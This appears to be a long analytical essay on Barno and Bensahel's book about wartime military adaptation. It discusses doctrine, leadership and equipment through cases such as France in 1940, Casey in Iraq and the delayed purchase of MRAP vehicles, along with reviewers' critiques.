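# Adaptation under Fire: David Barno and Nora Bensahel on how militaries change in wartime and what fast technological change demands of them

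## The book's question and its three-part framework

*Adaptation under Fire: How Militaries Change in Wartime* (Oxford University Press, 2020), by David Barno and Nora Bensahel, is about what armies do when the war they are fighting differs from the one they prepared for. Barno, a retired US Army lieutenant general, commanded US and coalition forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005. Bensahel is a political scientist who, according to the publisher's biographical notes, held senior positions at the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security, which both do defense research. Barno and Bensahel teach at Johns Hopkins University.

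Barno and Bensahel (2020), in *Adaptation under Fire*, ask whether the US military is adaptable enough to win the wars of the 21st century. In *Falling into the Adaptation Gap* (2020), an article for the website War on the Rocks, they wrote that after four years of work they were "deeply concerned that the answer is no." In Part I of the book they define their terms, set out a framework of three elements (doctrine, technology and leadership) and apply it to 20th-century wars. Part II is about the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In Part III they assess the US military against the demands of future wars and recommend reforms.

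### Being wrong and correcting it

Barno and Bensahel start from the premise that nobody can reliably forecast the next war. They take it from Robert Gates, a former US Secretary of Defense, who said of American predictions since Vietnam, "We have never once gotten it right." They point out that in early 2001, both a 20-year American war in Afghanistan and Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea were unimaginable. Joshua Huminski, who reviewed the book for Diplomatic Courier, quotes a longer version of the remark, in which Gates spoke of the "nature and location" of the next engagement. Barno and Bensahel are mostly concerned with mistakes about its nature, which are more serious. An army sent to an unexpected country may still be able to fight as it has trained, but one that meets an unexpected kind of fighting has trained for the wrong thing and probably bought the wrong equipment too.

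If forecasts fail, an army needs some other standard for its preparations. *Adaptation Under Fire* takes one from the British historian Michael Howard, who was writing about doctrine, the written and taught principles for how a military's forces fight. Howard thought doctrine could be wrong when war came, as long as the military had the "capacity to get it right quickly when the moment arrives." Bryon Greenwald (2021), reviewing the book for *Joint Force Quarterly*, gives Howard's view with the condition that the prediction must not be "too badly wrong." Forecasters therefore still have to keep the error small enough for an army to correct before it loses.

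Williamson Murray came to a similar view in his historical study *Military Adaptation in War* (2011). He found that armies that evaluated their peacetime exercises honestly adapted faster once they were fighting. His counterexample is Britain's Royal Air Force, which failed before the Second World War to deal with the problem of finding its targets, let alone hitting them, and was still failing in the war's early years. An army can therefore pursue good preparation and adaptability together, and Barno and Bensahel ask for both.

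Barno and Bensahel define adaptation as "change in ways that keep pace with environmental demands," as quoted in Wavell Room's review of *Adaptation under Fire*. They use the term for changes a military makes after a war has begun, in response to what it learns from the fighting, and call changes made in peacetime innovation. The adaptation gap is the difference between the war a military predicted and the war it actually fights. They expect this gap to grow because of strategic uncertainty, new domains of warfare and the speed of change.

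The name is a little misleading because the gap measures the error in a forecast rather than the ability to adapt. Two armies with equally bad forecasts may recover at very different speeds. Greenwald and Huminski both call it the "adaptability gap," which sounds like a shortage of skill.

Reviewers also disagree about what separates adaptation from innovation, apart from whether the change happens in war or peace. Rebecca Marlow, reviewing *Adaptation Under Fire* for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports Barno and Bensahel's view that an army has sufficient resources but too little time in war, and ample time but too few resources in peace. In Huminski's account, peacetime often brings more resources. Murray does not settle the disagreement, because his distinction does not rest on resources. He holds that peacetime planners have time to think, while an army at war has little time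 and faces an enemy who is also adapting, but gets combat results that are useful if someone learns from them.

All three writers agree about time, and the framework depends on little else. Marlow and Huminski may each be right about resources, but for different people, because a government at war can spend freely while the troops who need a particular item go without it. Huminski himself quotes the line that "the commanders were at war, but the acquisition programs were not."

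### Why armies resist change

All organizations resist change, and Barno and Bensahel argue in their first chapter that militaries resist it more than others. They give four reasons: the uncertainty of the battlefield, an adversary who reacts, the radical difference between peace and war, and the existential consequences of failure. For example, a commander whose attack fails may be unable to tell a bad method from bad luck. A solution may stop working once the enemy has studied it. No exercise reproduces combat, so a new method stays largely untested until lives depend on it. And when defeat could destroy the army or the state, officers have a defensible reason to keep whatever worked last time.

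Murray adds a cause that armies cannot simply remove. They drill recruits into obedience because discipline holds a unit together under fire, but to adapt, they also need those same people to question what their superiors tell them.

James Carafano, a retired Army officer at the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, writes in *December 2020 Book Reviews* (2020) that a military is a rigid bureaucracy but also instills in its members a drive to prevail whatever the obstacles. He is right, and two of Barno and Bensahel's four reasons why wartime change is hard support him, since a reacting enemy and the prospect of annihilation are also strong motives for changing fast. The four reasons are not enough to predict which armies will manage to change. Barno and Bensahel thought that existing scholarship did not explain this well enough either, so they built their framework to explain it.

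### Doctrine, technology and leadership

An army has to write doctrine, buy weapons and educate leaders before a war begins, and it may prepare for the wrong enemy or the wrong place. Barno and Bensahel ask how readily each of these three elements can change when that happens.

Barno and Bensahel examine wartime adaptation at three levels. The tactical level is the unit in contact with the enemy. The theater level is the command that runs a whole campaign. The institutional level includes Pentagon offices and the military services, such as the Army and Navy, which train and equip forces.

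Doctrine is adaptable when it leaves officers room to depart from it. Marlow notes that when Barno and Bensahel compare the German and French armies at the start of the Second World War, they stress the presence or absence of initiative more than the accuracy of each army's written doctrine. The German army practiced what the US military now calls mission command, in which a superior tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them decide how.

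To adapt technology, soldiers in the field need the creativity to build a fix from what they have and a way to spread it quickly to other units. Officials at home need to hear from those soldiers and then get the equipment through an acquisition system built for slower purchases.

Leadership also differs by level. A tactical leader has to read the battlefield quickly, abandon accepted procedures that are failing, and tell superiors candidly that the organization must change. Theater commanders find it harder to see the need for change. They have to look for ideas throughout the chain of command and then drive the change through their own formations.

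Barno and Bensahel say that leadership "may be the most important factor of all." According to Marlow, they hold that strong leaders, unlike weak ones, can overcome deficiencies in doctrine and technology. This is plausible, since somebody has to notice that a manual is wrong and revise it. It is also hard to test, because every change in doctrine or equipment has a person behind it, and a historian can always credit or blame that person instead.

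The chapter layout makes the test even harder. Scott Lipkowitz, in a summary for New Books Network, reports that Barno and Bensahel call for adaptive leaders at all three levels, but their leadership chapters cover only the tactical and theater levels. They discuss the senior Pentagon officials who resisted buying better-protected vehicles for Iraq as part of technology, though that was surely a failure of leadership too. If so, the book understates its case for the importance of leaders.

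The same episode shows a limit to what good leaders can make up for. In Barno and Bensahel's own telling, even the best improvisation at the front could not adequately protect troops from roadside bombs, because they needed vehicles that only the institution could buy. The general claim probably needs the qualification that a strong leader can compensate for poor equipment only within the reach of his own command.

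### What the framework leaves out

Reviewers received the book well. Most of them come from the armed forces or the defense-policy world, including Carafano, who called it "a magisterial survey," and Greenwald, who called it "a solid and useful addition to the literature." Tyler Cowen, an economist outside that world, praised "how much substance there is in this book per page" on Marginal Revolution. Most of the objections also come from these favorable reviewers.

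Huminski thinks the division between peace and war is artificial. Barno and Bensahel's own examples show senior officials still absorbed in long-term programs during two wars, although the division seems to imply that the Pentagon moved onto a war footing after 2001. This evidence supports their diagnosis but weakens their definition, under which those officials were deciding whether to adapt even though they still worked as if at peace. Barno and Bensahel also count what they call grayzone conflicts, contests kept below the threshold of all-out war, among the challenges ahead. The definition will fit these even less well, because it is often impossible to say on which day such a conflict began.

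Huminski is also puzzled that culture is not a separate element. Barno and Bensahel reply that culture is part of all three elements. That is true, but a reader who classifies a problem under technology can miss its cultural cause. For example, when an office defends its own program against a better commercial product, the dispute is about technology, but it may well be caused by what the office rewards and punishes.

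The defense scholar Frank Hoffman made the other choice in *Mars Adapting*, a book on the same subject. StrategyPage's review lists "cultural flexibility" among his main factors, along with decentralized leadership and the speed at which new practices spread across the force. Hoffman follows how a lesson moves through an organization, while Barno and Bensahel sort changes by what is being changed. The two approaches are compatible, and the three writers discussed both books in the podcast *Change or Die* (2020).

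Politics is a more serious omission. Huminski argues that the US went years without a counterinsurgency strategy in Iraq (a plan to defeat an armed movement by force and by protecting and winning over the population) because political leaders would not admit there was an insurgency. Carafano likewise finds that Barno and Bensahel acknowledge forces outside the military's control but spend little time on them. If politicians ruled out the alternatives, some of the blame placed on generals belongs to those politicians.

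Carafano also complains that training is missing. Barno and Bensahel have a fair answer, since they treat training under doctrine in chapter 10 and fault American exercises for giving units too little opportunity to practice adapting. A passage Cowen quotes from the historical chapters also describes how the interwar German army rehearsed mission orders in exercises and criticized its own commanders without regard for rank. Still, putting training under doctrine is awkward, because an army can print mission command in its manuals and punish initiative in every exercise. Separating the two would make it easier for readers to see which one governs the army's behavior.

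The book treats military education as part of leadership. Greenwald objects that Barno and Bensahel unfairly attribute the same faults to every school. The Joint Advanced Warfighting School, where he teaches, gives its students more than 40 assessments and does fail colonels.

In a review of *Adaptation under Fire* for Strategic Studies Quarterly, Air Force captain James Kennedy calls its concentration on the Army and land wars its biggest flaw. Barno and Bensahel defend this focus by arguing that most future wars will still depend on "battles to control the land and its people," a line that Marlow quotes. That is a good reason to study armies, but it doesn't justify a verdict on the whole US military, which also has to fight at sea and in the air, and which they themselves expect to fight in space and cyberspace. Huminski suspects that ground forces are the most adaptable part of the military.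 If he is right, a wider sample would have made the book's assessment more pessimistic.

### What the cases can prove

Greenwald calls the book's examples "necessarily selective," and the way Barno and Bensahel selected them limits what they can show. Part I sets successes beside failures for each element, but Marlow observes that some of the analyses in Part II have no such counterpart. Cases chosen because they went conspicuously well or badly can show how adaptation happens, and a single good one can refute the belief that armies never change quickly. But finding out how often adaptability wins wars, or how much leadership matters compared with doctrine, would also require counting the rigid armies that won and the adaptable ones that lost. Hindsight can also distort the examples, because the same change of course looks adaptable if the general wins and erratic if he loses.

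The book's comparison of the German and French armies is stronger than its contrast between two theater commanders, William Slim in Burma and William Westmoreland in Vietnam. The German and French armies had come out of the same earlier war and then fought each other, so the difference in their doctrines could plausibly explain the result. Slim and Westmoreland faced different enemies in different decades. Carafano adds that Barno and Bensahel rely mostly on secondary literature for these older wars, and that some of the history is out of date.

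Barno and Bensahel could draw on Barno's own experience of the recent wars. Kennedy finds their criticism of the top commanders especially convincing because Barno once held the Afghan command. But David McKiernan, the commander they fault in Afghanistan, arrived three years after Barno had left, and a reader might reasonably also want an outsider's account of 2003 to 2005, when Barno was in command.

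The best evidence comes from comparing levels within one war. In Iraq, the soldiers at the front and the officials in Washington belonged to the same military and faced the same enemy in the same years. The soldiers adapted much faster, and national character cannot explain that difference. The difficulty of the work might explain some of it, because the problems at the higher levels are more complicated, as Wavell Room concedes in an otherwise admiring review.

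## Doctrine and leadership: who changed course and who did not

Armies write most of their doctrine in peacetime, from what they remember of earlier wars. In the book's chapter *The Role of Doctrine*, Barno and Bensahel argue that an army keeps its doctrine adaptable by revising it constantly, taking suggestions from every rank and spreading the changes quickly. They illustrate this with Germany and France in the Second World War and with Israel and Egypt in 1973.

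### France in 1940 and Israel in 1973

French generals had won the First World War at a terrible cost in lives. Barno and Bensahel write that no large part of the French officer corps ever examined the lessons of that war. French leaders assumed the next European war would look much like the last, concluded from their casualties that attacking was ruinous and indecisive, and built their doctrine around defense. They had better experience to draw on, because by 1918, according to an article on War on the Rocks, the French army had developed new ways of using different arms together and had become innovative and aggressive.

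Losing the First World War gave the Germans more reason to ask what had gone wrong, and their practice with mission orders helped them in the next war. In May 1940 German tank commanders crossed the Meuse and drove for the Channel faster than some of their superiors wanted, while French headquarters sent orders for a front line that had already moved.

France fell in six weeks, so its army had very little time to adapt. The French also had both a bad plan and a lack of initiative, so the campaign cannot show which hurt them more. *Lessons from the Past*, published by the Association of the United States Army, emphasizes the plan and a misreading of how new technology had changed war.

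The 1973 war is a better test, because the side with the more accurate plan was in trouble by the end. Egyptian planners knew that Israel would rely on tanks and aircraft, so they gave their infantry portable antitank missiles and covered the crossing of the Suez Canal with antiaircraft missiles. Israeli tanks counterattacked with little infantry or artillery support and lost heavily. Murray (2014), in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, writes that the tactical skill of armies they had underrated surprised the Israelis more than the timing of the attack did. Within ten days the Israelis had brought infantry and artillery back into the fight and crossed the canal. The Egyptians had rehearsed their crossing for years, and did badly once they advanced beyond what they had rehearsed.

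This supports Barno and Bensahel's emphasis on initiative. But rigid soldiers were only partly to blame for the Egyptian failure, because President Anwar Sadat ordered the advance to relieve pressure on Syria, over his chief of staff's objections.

### The counterinsurgency manual

The US Army was coming out of Vietnam and had just created a command to run its training and doctrine when it studied the 1973 Arab-Israeli war closely. It saw the fighting in the Sinai and the Golan Heights as a preview of the tank war it might have to fight in Europe. This work led to AirLand Battle, a doctrine for defeating a Soviet offensive, which the Army used against Iraq in 1991. Barno and Bensahel say that AirLand Battle rejected counterinsurgency as a mission. That made some sense, since the Soviet army was the greater danger and few officers wanted another Vietnam, but as a result the Army taught its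 next generation very little about fighting guerrillas, despite its years of experience.

This hurt the Army in Afghanistan and Iraq. It issued a stopgap manual in 2004, but the wider effort to adapt its doctrine took more than four years by Barno and Bensahel's count. They credit the new manual, FM 3-24, to an unusual series of events and a few determined people, above all David Petraeus, who bypassed the Army's normal process for writing doctrine.

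Petraeus had returned from Iraq in 2005 to run the Army's center at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which oversees much of its doctrine. He assigned the manual to a team led by Conrad Crane, a military historian, and in February 2006 invited scholars, journalists and human rights advocates to criticize a draft. The Army and the Marine Corps published the manual together that December. Greenwald says Petraeus produced it "in record time." This fits with Barno and Bensahel's complaint about delay, because the writing took about a year but the Army had let years pass before starting.

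Huminski calls FM 3-24 a success "in spite of the Pentagon, not because of it." That seems right, and it makes the manual an awkward example of adaptable doctrine, because its success depended on a general who evaded official procedures, and there may not be such a general next time.

Some units adapted before the new doctrine was written. In 2005 Colonel H. R. McMaster's cavalry regiment cleared the northern city of Tal Afar and stayed to protect its people, and FM 3-24 used the operation as a model. Good colonels could evidently adapt without a manual, but written doctrine would have most helped the others, who had to work out the same lessons through some painful experience.

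In Afghanistan, the Army's civil affairs soldiers, who deal with local governments and populations, changed their methods early in the war. By 2003 this had produced the first provincial reconstruction teams, small groups of soldiers and civilian officials who lived in a province and worked together on security, local government and rebuilding. Barno and Bensahel call the change rapid, while Huminski says the teams developed slowly because the invasion of Iraq diverted resources from Afghanistan. They may be describing different stages. A few officers could invent a team quickly, but covering the country took people and money that Washington was sending elsewhere. Unlike a counterinsurgency manual, a small team also didn't challenge anyone's view of what the Army was for.

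### Slim and Westmoreland

Barno and Bensahel present their older leadership cases in pairs. At the tactical level, they praise Captain John Abizaid, who changed his company's plan during the 1983 invasion of Grenada, and fault Lieutenant Colonel Robert McDade, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam in 1965. At the theater level, they contrast William Slim in Burma with William Westmoreland in Vietnam.

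Slim took over in March 1942, halfway through the longest retreat in the history of the British Army. The Japanese kept beating his troops by moving through the jungle, blocking the road behind them and waiting for them to fall back. Slim had his men learn to live and patrol in the jungle. He told surrounded units to hold their positions and arranged for aircraft to supply them. In February 1944 a surrounded force in the coastal Arakan region held out this way, and the Japanese, who had counted on capturing British stores, ran short of food first. Slim also held officers responsible for making sure their men took their malaria tablets, because he was losing far more soldiers to disease than to combat.

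Slim was also willing to drop his own plans. Early in 1945 the Japanese pulled back behind the Irrawaddy River instead of fighting in front of it as he had expected, so he secretly sent a corps south to seize their supply center at Meiktila. MWI Book Club's *Defeat Into Victory* (2026), a podcast episode on Slim's memoir, describes the outcome as an "extraordinary reversal" by an army given such low priority that its own soldiers called it forgotten.

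Westmoreland commanded in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968. He tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and his headquarters measured progress largely by counting enemy dead. He kept to this strategy of attrition even though the enemy could limit its losses by choosing when to fight. The Marines put squads into villages to live and fight alongside local militia, but Westmoreland thought he had too few troops to do this everywhere. Some historians now think he paid more attention to protecting villages than his reputation suggests. President Lyndon Johnson limited his options by barring him from invading North Vietnam or sending ground troops into Laos to cut the North's supply routes.

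The comparison is loose, but it suggests that commanders may change course more readily when failure is obvious. Slim could not mistake the loss of Burma for progress, while Westmoreland had steadily improving figures that he could take as evidence his approach was working.

### MacFarland in Ramadi

Colonel Sean MacFarland's brigade took over Ramadi, the capital of Anbar province in western Iraq, in June 2006. *Anbar Awakens* (Smith and MacFarland, 2008), which MacFarland wrote with one of his staff officers, reports that the area had over three times as many attacks per head as any other in the country. Fewer than a hundred police came to work. A first revolt by local tribes against al-Qaeda had collapsed the previous winter after a series of assassinations.

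MacFarland told Stars and Stripes, the US military's newspaper, that his orders amounted to "Fix Ramadi, and don't create another Fallujah," a city that American troops had badly damaged when they retook it in 2004. This is a plain example of mission command, because the orders set a goal and one limit but left the method to him.

Earlier units had lived on large bases outside Ramadi and driven in to patrol, so insurgents could watch the roads and plant bombs along them. MacFarland moved companies into buildings in the contested neighborhoods, while American policy was to pull troops back to big bases. His brigade had borrowed the method from McMaster's regiment while serving in Tal Afar.

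He also needed police. His officers moved the recruiting center close to friendly tribes and told only sympathetic sheikhs when to send men. They put the first new stations where recruits would guard their own tribes. Nearly 4,000 men joined between June and December. The brigade's officers also stopped telling the sheikhs that the Americans would soon leave, and promised to stay until they had beaten al-Qaeda.

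The tribes came over to the Americans gradually. On August 21 al-Qaeda bombed a new police station, then murdered a sheikh who had helped with recruiting and desecrated his body, which pushed several undecided tribes toward the Americans. On September 9 more than 50 sheikhs met with MacFarland and announced what they called the Anbar Awakening. When gunmen attacked a tribe east of the city in November, the brigade called off a battalion-sized operation hours before it was due to start and went to the tribe's defense.

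By February 2007, contacts with insurgents had fallen by almost 70 percent. In nine months, the brigade and its attached units had lost 85 dead and more than 500 wounded.

Smith and MacFarland share the credit in describing their own success. They say that al-Qaeda overplayed its hand, that its assassinations had brought younger and bolder sheikhs to power, and that Sunnis feared what would happen to them if the Americans left. Malkasian, in *Anbar's Illusions*, ranks Anbar among the greatest American successes of the war, though his subtitle calls it a failure. The Islamic State, al-Qaeda in Iraq's successor, captured Ramadi in 2015. It would be unfair to blame a brigade commander for that, because his methods for winning a city could not settle how Sunnis and Shia would share power in Iraq.

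### Casey in Baghdad

George Casey commanded all coalition forces in Iraq from July 2004 to February 2007, so MacFarland served under him. Casey planned to build up the Iraqi army and police and hand security over to them. By the summer of 2006, nearly 3,000 Iraqis a month were dying and militias had infiltrated the police. Barno and Bensahel write that Casey saw this happen "without ever revisiting his fundamental assumptions," and that this made an effective counterinsurgency campaign impossible.

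Casey (2012) remembers it differently in *Strategic Reflections*. He recalls telling the Iraq Study Group, a panel appointed by Congress, that he had adjusted his strategy, plans and troop levels as conditions changed. Late in 2006 he and the Iraqi ministers planned to put American soldiers, Iraqi soldiers and police together in 35 stations across Baghdad, similar to what MacFarland was doing. He asked for two more brigades for the capital and two Marine battalions for Anbar, about 9,000 troops in all. He opposed sending more because he thought extra Americans would have only a temporary, local effect and would give Iraqi leaders less reason to settle their differences. President George W. Bush sent about 20,000 and replaced him with Petraeus.

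Casey changed his methods but kept the underlying assumption that security would last only if Iraqis took it over soon. He admits that he offered the president only one course, a faster handover, and should have offered several. Barno and Bensahel's criticism of him is close to this. The assumption was not foolish. Violence fell steeply in 2007 and 2008, but historians still argue about how much the additional troops contributed.

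Casey, like Westmoreland, had encouraging numbers. Iraqi forces had grown to more than 325,000, and he could show the White House that only four provinces averaged more than ten attacks a day. One of the four was Baghdad, where sectarian violence was killing 150 to 250 people each week.

Barno and Bensahel's word "impossible" is too strong, since MacFarland was running an effective campaign under Casey's command. A fairer criticism is that Casey did not make Ramadi the model for the rest of the country soon enough.

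### The pattern, and the politicians

Barno and Bensahel rate adaptation in both wars as generally good at the tactical level and call the failures above it "abysmal." In one case of tactical adaptation in 2001, Captain Mark Nutsch and 11 other Special Forces soldiers, some of whom had barely ridden before, fought on horseback alongside an Afghan warlord and helped drive the Taliban from power. Barno and Bensahel count both Casey and General David McKiernan, who commanded in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009, among the leaders who failed to adapt. Kennedy adds that top leaders at times resisted the changes their tactical commanders were trying to make.

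According to Marlow, one of the book's explanations is that the theater commanders, unlike junior officers, struggled to get beyond the Army's post-Vietnam thinking. But Petraeus belonged to the same generation as those commanders and had written his doctoral thesis on the lessons of Vietnam.

Abizaid's career suggests another explanation. Barno and Bensahel admire how he adapted as a captain in Grenada. By 2004 he was head of US Central Command, and he was Casey's immediate superior throughout Casey's time in Iraq. If a proven adapter oversaw the campaign they condemn, the trouble may lie more in the job than in the kind of person who reaches the top. A captain sees within hours whether a change has worked, while a theater commander may wait a year and also has to persuade two governments to support the change.

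Huminski blames politicians for refusing to admit that Iraq had an insurgency. He also argues that the military did not plan for the occupation because politicians expected that it would not need to. Lamb and Franco's (2015) chapter for the National Defense University on how Washington ran both wars, *National-Level Coordination and Implementation*, is subtitled "How System Attributes Trumped Leadership."

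Casey's memoir provides some support. He reported to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for all but two months of his command, and as he saw it, Washington did not begin reviewing its strategy in earnest until Rumsfeld resigned. Washington had also split authority in Iraq between the general and the ambassador. Iraqi politicians restricted operations against Shia militias, and outgoing American commanders complained to Casey that they seemed to want a secure Baghdad more than Iraq's leaders did.

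The objection works well for 2003, when Casey was not yet in Iraq, and fairly well for his first two years there. It is much weaker for the end of 2006, when the president was looking for a different strategy and Casey was defending the existing one. Before Casey took command, Bush had also said he would use "measured force or overwhelming force" as needed, which Casey found comforting. Politicians chose the goal of an early handover and deserve a large share of the blame for the delay, but they did not stop Casey from telling them that the goal was failing.

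Barno has a personal stake in these judgments. The number of provincial reconstruction teams grew while he held the Afghan command, so one of the successes the book describes is partly his own. For several months he commanded in Afghanistan while Casey commanded in Iraq, both under Abizaid. He knew from experience how much freedom a theater commander had, but he was also assessing a colleague's campaign.

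### What Barno and Bensahel would change

Barno and Bensahel want the military to add adaptation to the principles of war, the short list of maxims, such as surprise and mass, that every officer learns. They complain elsewhere that the military has too much doctrine, and another maxim will not do much by itself. Their training proposals are more promising. American exercises tend to follow predictable scenarios. Barno and Bensahel favor free play, in which the opposing side may do whatever it thinks will win, so a commander can lose and has to think again. They also want units to train for long periods without digital networks, which a capable enemy would try to cut.

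Barno and Bensahel would have superiors grade adaptability in each officer's annual fitness report. They would also strengthen mission command, which they think growing risk aversion is weakening, especially at bases at home. The two proposals could conflict, because an officer worried about a grade may take fewer risks. Neither would have much direct effect on commanders like Casey and McKiernan, whom presidents choose. Any effect at that level would have to come from more adaptable captains becoming more adaptable generals, and Abizaid's case gives some reason for caution about that. Barno and Bensahel also propose bringing younger people before senior leaders, which would at least get news from places like Ramadi to the top sooner.

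Barno and Bensahel also want to reform officer education, which they think can encourage officers to think alike, and to send more officers to civilian graduate schools. Greenwald agrees that reform would help but defends the war colleges. He cites the demanding assessments at his own school and the growing number of civilian professors, whom the colleges hired to make courses more rigorous and bring in outside ideas. He also thinks comparing the war colleges with a school like the one at Johns Hopkins where the two teach is illogical. That school picks its students, whose average age is 26, from a strong field and prepares them for junior posts. The war colleges take almost 600 senior officers a year, many of them competent rather than brilliant, and try to make them think and communicate better.

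Greenwald, like Barno and Bensahel, has a professional interest in the matter, but he is persuasive about what a war college can reasonably achieve. He is less convincing on conformity, because a school can fail weak students and still reward strong ones for agreeing with each other. Civilian schooling does not reliably prevent such conformity either. Petraeus had a doctorate from Princeton, but Abizaid had a master's degree from Harvard and Casey had one from the University of Denver.

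## Technology: improvisation at the front and resistance at home

A commander can change a plan by giving an order, but somebody has to make new equipment. In Barno and Bensahel's account, soldiers improvise equipment at the front, and officials at home buy what soldiers cannot build.

Barno and Bensahel's older examples are French tanks in the First World War and American tanks in the Second. The French lost more than half the tanks they sent into their first tank attack, in April 1917. By then Colonel Jean-Baptiste Estienne, the artillery officer behind the program, was working directly with the carmaker Louis Renault on a light tank with a rotating turret, despite objections from armaments officials. French factories built about 3,000 of them. In Normandy in 1944, American soldiers welded steel from German beach obstacles to the front of their tanks as teeth to plow through hedgerows.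 Army workshops fitted hundreds of tanks this way within weeks.

The same American tanks, mostly Shermans, had thinner armor and weaker guns than the best German ones, and the heavier Pershing reached Europe only in early 1945. Marlow reports that the book treats the Sherman as an institutional failure. She finds this chapter "less cohesive and comprehensive" than the others in Part I. Carafano does not say which parts of the book's history are out of date, but its account of the Sherman may be one of them. Some historians now defend the Army's choice of a reliable tank that it could ship across an ocean and repair in large numbers, so officials who turn down a request from the front may have a good reason.

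### Scrap metal and Apaches

American troops drove into Iraq in Humvees, light trucks, most of which had no armor. When insurgents began planting roadside bombs, soldiers bolted and welded scrap metal to the doors and called it hillbilly armor. Barno and Bensahel write that soldiers and marines overhauled their maintenance shops to produce it and that the designs spread quickly through the war zone.

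In early 2002, Apache helicopter pilots in Afghanistan had to support infantry fighting in high mountains. The Army had bought the Apache to attack enemy tanks deep behind the front, and had trained its crews to hover and fire from a distance. Hovering is hard in thin air, so the pilots attacked while moving instead. The change was as much in tactics as in technology, and the pilots made it quickly partly because they didn't need approval to buy anything.

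Hillbilly armor could not fully protect a Humvee, because the vehicle can carry only so much extra steel and its flat bottom takes the full force of a bomb buried in the road.

### Twenty months for a better truck

Vehicles that could survive such a bomb already existed. Mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, are armored trucks that sit high off the ground and have a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast outward. South Africa used them in the 1970s. *Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni, 2010) reports that the Pentagon began testing them in 2000 and had fewer than two dozen in Iraq in 2003, mainly for clearing roads and disposing of bombs.

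Monthly bomb incidents in Iraq rose from 22 in June 2003 to more than 600 in June 2004 and more than 2,000 by June 2006. The Pentagon first responded by building more Humvees with factory-fitted armor, raising production from 51 a month to 400 in about a year. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq formally asked for 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs). The Marine Corps office that handled such requests stopped work on this one in August, apparently because the Corps had just decided to replace its existing Humvees with armored ones. The office never formally answered the request or passed it to the joint system for all the services.

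Commanders in western Iraq tried again through the joint system in May and July 2006, asking for 1,185 vehicles in all. They got approval that October, 20 months after the first request. Meanwhile, the US ordered similar vehicles for the Iraqi army in May 2006, and the first arrived 90 days after the contract was signed.

Gansler and his colleagues found hardly anyone willing to defend the delay on the record, but they list the likely reasons. An MRAP weighed 7 to 25 tons and could not cross 72 percent of the world's bridges, while the services wanted lighter forces that could deploy quickly. Buying MRAPs might also take money from the vehicle the services were developing to replace the Humvee. And a large order made little sense if the war was nearly over, as Casey and the White House kept predicting.

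Robert Gates became Secretary of Defense in December 2006. In May 2007 he declared MRAPs the Pentagon's top acquisition priority, and he approved a task force that put all the decision makers in one room. The Pentagon gave contracts to nine manufacturers and placed orders before it had finished testing. The number of approved vehicles rose from 1,185 to 15,374 in less than a year. The Pentagon eventually bought about 27,000 for $45 billion, according to Time.

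Barno and Bensahel credit Gates's direct intervention for the large numbers. He deserves credit, but the program had started before he took office, and the target had already reached 6,738 by February 2007. Congress had also lost patience with the Pentagon over body armor and Humvees, and often gave the Pentagon more money than it asked for.

### Were the MRAPs worth it?

MRAPs protected the people inside them. Gansler and colleagues cite Defense Department casualty rates of 6 percent for MRAPs and 22 percent for armored Humvees. Other official claims varied widely. A Marine general told Congress in 2007 that MRAPs were four to five times safer than armored Humvees. Breaking Defense (2012) quotes a Pentagon claim that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than those in Humvees.

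In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (2011), the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan asked whether units with MRAPs lost fewer soldiers. They used 71 months of data on about a fifth of the Army's battalions in one theater to compare each battalion's monthly deaths with the number of light, medium and heavy vehicles it had. Their fuller models adjusted for the month, the province and the unit. The Pentagon made them withhold the vehicles' names, but Inside Defense's *MRAP Money* identifies the heavy type as the MRAP.

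They estimated that a heavy vehicle cost $780,000 over three years, including transport, fuel and repairs, and a medium one $345,000. Replacing 100 medium vehicles with heavy ones therefore cost about $1.2 million more a month. They valued a life at $7.5 million, a common figure in American cost-benefit analysis, so the swap had to save about one life every six months to be worth the money. But they found almost no difference in infantry units' deaths between the two types. Replacing light vehicles with medium ones did seem worth the money for infantry.

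The MRAP program office reacted sharply. Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser who had publicized the delay, argued that the economists should have compared deaths per attack. In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) agreed that an MRAP was safer once a bomb went off, but pointed out that insurgents could attack soldiers on foot instead and that soldiers who felt safer might take more risks. Armored units in their data used tanks less once they had MRAPs. They also conceded that their data missed some early MRAPs.

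Rohlfs and Sullivan are right to account for behavior, but their estimates are imprecise, and failing to detect a benefit does not prove there was none. They also found that the MRAPs arrived in a relatively calm period. By their rough calculation, in a more violent period the vehicles might have saved infantrymen's lives at $1.4 million to $4.1 million each, well below their threshold. If so, the study supports Barno and Bensahel's complaint about the delay, even though it casts doubt on the purchase. The study also makes it hard to accept, without better evidence, two senators' 2007 estimate that the delay had caused 621 to 742 deaths.

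MRAPs also hindered counterinsurgency. Amble (2014) recalls in *On MRAPs; or Protecting Troops and Eroding Local Support in Baghdad* that angry residents asked him in 2008 why the Americans had torn down their power lines. The government supplied only a few hours of electricity a day, so neighbors had strung their own cables from shared generators, and the tall vehicles snagged them. Amble had no doubt that MRAPs saved soldiers' lives, but he could not say whether they helped the war effort overall. Santiago and Cusack (2017), two Army officers, add in *Applicability of the Law of Requisite Variety in Major Military System Acquisition* that MRAPs reduced soldiers' contact with local people. Senior leaders expected commanders to use the vehicles, which limited the commanders' options.

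This criticism of the program Washington eventually ran is fair, but it does less to justify the officials who had stalled it. The marines had originally asked for a mixed fleet, with vehicles for the riskier missions equal in number to only about 30 percent of their Humvees. Buying that fleet in 2005 would have protected troops on the most dangerous roads as the bombing got worse. Instead, the services bought almost none of the vehicles and then, under pressure from Congress and Gates, bought thousands.

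### DCGS-A and Palantir

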